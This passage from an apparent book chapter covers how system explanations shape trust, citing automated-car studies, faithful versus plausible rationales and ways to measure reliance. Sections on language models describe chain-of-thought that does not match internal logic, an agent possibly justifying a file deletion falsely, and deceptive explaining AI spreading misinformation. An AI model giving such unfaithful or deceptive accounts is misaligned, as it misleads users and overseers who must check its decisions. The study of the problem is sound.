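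In the experiment Garlan reported, however, explanations made people much better at judging a robot's plans. Those participants could see the priorities and an alternative plan, so they knew what to check and had the information to do so.

Explanations can also lower trust in a system that deserves it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that people trusted a trustworthy system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which explain why a system did one thing rather than another, led to more trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them.

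### A car that drives well and explains itself badly

Explanations can also damage trust when they contain errors. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short simulated videos of an automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person watched nine scenes three times, and only the explanation changed between viewings. It was either correct, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the reason and the car's action. The analysis covers only scenes in which the car drove properly.

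| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
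| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked wrong explanations, and they also lost confidence in the driving, even though they could see that it had not changed. Their confidence fell further when the car announced an action that would have caused an accident if carried out.

Whether this loss of confidence was reasonable depends on where the error came from. If the car's software mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist, "a cyclist is crossing" is a faithful explanation that exposes a fault in the car's vision. Passengers are right to be less confident, because the fault could matter on another road even though it did no harm this time. If the software recognised the pedestrian correctly and a separate component produced the wrong sentence, the driving is as safe as before and the loss of confidence is undeserved. Passengers cannot tell these cases apart.

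The experiment does not show that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because every video had an explanation. Watching the same scene three times probably made the errors easier to notice. The participants, whose average age was under 24, only said what they would prefer and never had to decide whether to take the wheel of a moving car.

Perhaps the most important limit is that these errors were obvious, since anyone can see whether a car is merging or whether the person in front of it is riding a bicycle. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Cabitza and others, in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system. Owners of heating controllers are more like those non-experts. A manufacturer may therefore keep their trust after a serious error they cannot see, but lose it over a harmless, visible one.

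### Faithful reasons and plausible stories

Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of an automated car that leaves the motorway. It might be avoiding a traffic jam, need fuel, or have reached its exit. Suppose the fuel is low, but the car is leaving because of a jam and would have done so with a full tank.

If the software reads its explanation from the decision process, as in GridStix, it will report the jam. Other software produces a story afterwards that fits what happened, as Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl did deliberately with their "rationalisations". Such a system might well give refuelling as the reason the car is leaving the motorway. The passenger would find this sensible and might prefer it to a terse message about congestion.

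The plausible story becomes a problem when she acts on it. If she knows of a cheaper filling station further on, she may tell the car to stay on the motorway, and it will take her into the jam. She would be intervening for a reason unrelated to why the car was leaving.

A plausible but inaccurate explanation may be good enough if the only aim is to put a passenger at ease, but it is no use for the other purposes of self-explanation. A developer looking for a fault would search in the wrong place, an operator with a veto would check the wrong premise, and an accident investigator might blame the wrong cause.

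Faithful explanations are especially valuable when the system's real reason is a bad one. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model that had learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. Experts could see this in an explanation of how the model worked and suspected that the pattern was spurious. Software that had learned to give the reasons a doctor would give might have hidden the pattern, because no doctor would say that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

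Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A designer who uses LIME may intend to give people the true reason but give only an approximation, because the simple model that LIME fits can be wrong.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models can easily produce plausible explanations. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that lead to an answer and look like a record of how the model reached it. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020, later revised), which cites work by Turpin and others, these steps can be easy to understand without matching the model's internal logic.

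An omission of this kind is almost impossible to detect from a single explanation. Suppose a language model controls the heating by choosing from a list of possible plans, and it tends to pick whichever comes first. One night it chooses an early start and writes that the house loses heat quickly in cold weather, which may be entirely true. An engineer would have to shuffle the list and run the decision again to discover that the order mattered. If the choice changed, an explanation that never mentioned the order left out something that drove the decision.

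The same problem affects agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves. If an agent deletes a file and then explains that the file was a duplicate, someone should treat the explanation as evidence and check it. A separate log can show whether a duplicate existed and which command the agent gave, but not whether the agent deleted the file for that reason.

Explanations can also make a deliberate falsehood more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding in its title, and adds that such systems can increase belief in misinformation. A similar problem can arise even if a manufacturer does not intend to deceive anyone. If software learned from users' reactions which reasons they accept most readily, it would tend to become more persuasive, but this process would not ensure that its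 reasons were true.

### Checking explanations against the record

The simplest safeguard is to compare each statement with the system's log before anyone reads it. If a ferry's language model generates a message for passengers that a kayak is crossing, the software can check whether the sensors have detected one. The causal trees that Blumreiter and colleagues describe include such a check, since the software considers a reason only if the conditions attached to it hold.

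But checking an explanation against the log can't show whether the facts it cites caused the decision. In the motorway example, the log would show that the fuel was low, so the false explanation would pass. To catch it, the software would have to repeat the decision with a full tank and find that the car still leaves the motorway. This takes extra computing, and it becomes harder when the decision depended on a long series of earlier ones.

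Even a perfect check would not protect people from a faulty sensor. If the ferry's sensors misidentify a floating branch as a kayak, the log and the explanation will match, but both will be wrong.

### Making correctness part of the definition

The stricter definition by Leue and colleagues requires an explanation to be provably correct and to measurably improve understanding. The first requirement excludes a plausible story about refuelling, but it doesn't exclude a placebo such as "the controller calculated that it should", which is true and could be proved from any model of the controller. Only the second requirement excludes the placebo. Engineers would have to test people's understanding and not just ask about it, since most people who received placebos in the nutrition app felt that they understood.

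A statement can also be correct and improve understanding but still mislead. In Winikoff's imaginary accident, for example, the car's first answer left out the failure to recognise the pedestrian. That answer would meet a standard applied to each sentence separately.

The definition is also difficult to apply in practice. Leue and colleagues argue that engineers can achieve correctness because the systems they have in mind correspond to models from the start. This is plausible for a coffee machine or a set of written rules, but engineers seldom have a model from which they could prove why a neural network controller made a particular choice. Strictly applied, the definition would rule out all explanations for many learned systems, even approximate ones that an engineer could use with care. It would make more sense as a requirement for safety-critical messages than as a definition of "explanation".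 Leue and colleagues have not tested with users whether explanations that meet it would make trust better founded.

### Measuring reliance instead of trust

To check whether an explanation has won unearned trust, a developer can compare how often people follow the system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. The developer cannot tell from trust scores or from how often people follow the system overall.

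The earlier example of the server operator shows the difference. Nine in ten of the software's proposals are right, though this figure is again illustrative.

| | Approves right proposals | Approves wrong proposals | Approves overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |

A developer who looked only at overall approval would choose the persuasive explanation, even though the operator can no longer catch mistakes with it. The gap between the first two columns is 30 points without an explanation, zero with the persuasive one and 75 with the informative one.

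People can also prefer explanations that help them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that made participants think before accepting an AI system's advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. This reduced over-reliance but also made participants less willing to accept correct advice. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones.

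Measuring reliance this way requires cases where the system is wrong, but a good system is rarely wrong. In a simulator, a trainer can add proposals she knows are wrong and record which ones the operator vetoes. She could give some operators real explanations, some placebos and some none. If the placebos raised approval as much as the real explanations did, for both right and wrong proposals, the real explanations would add little beyond persuasion.
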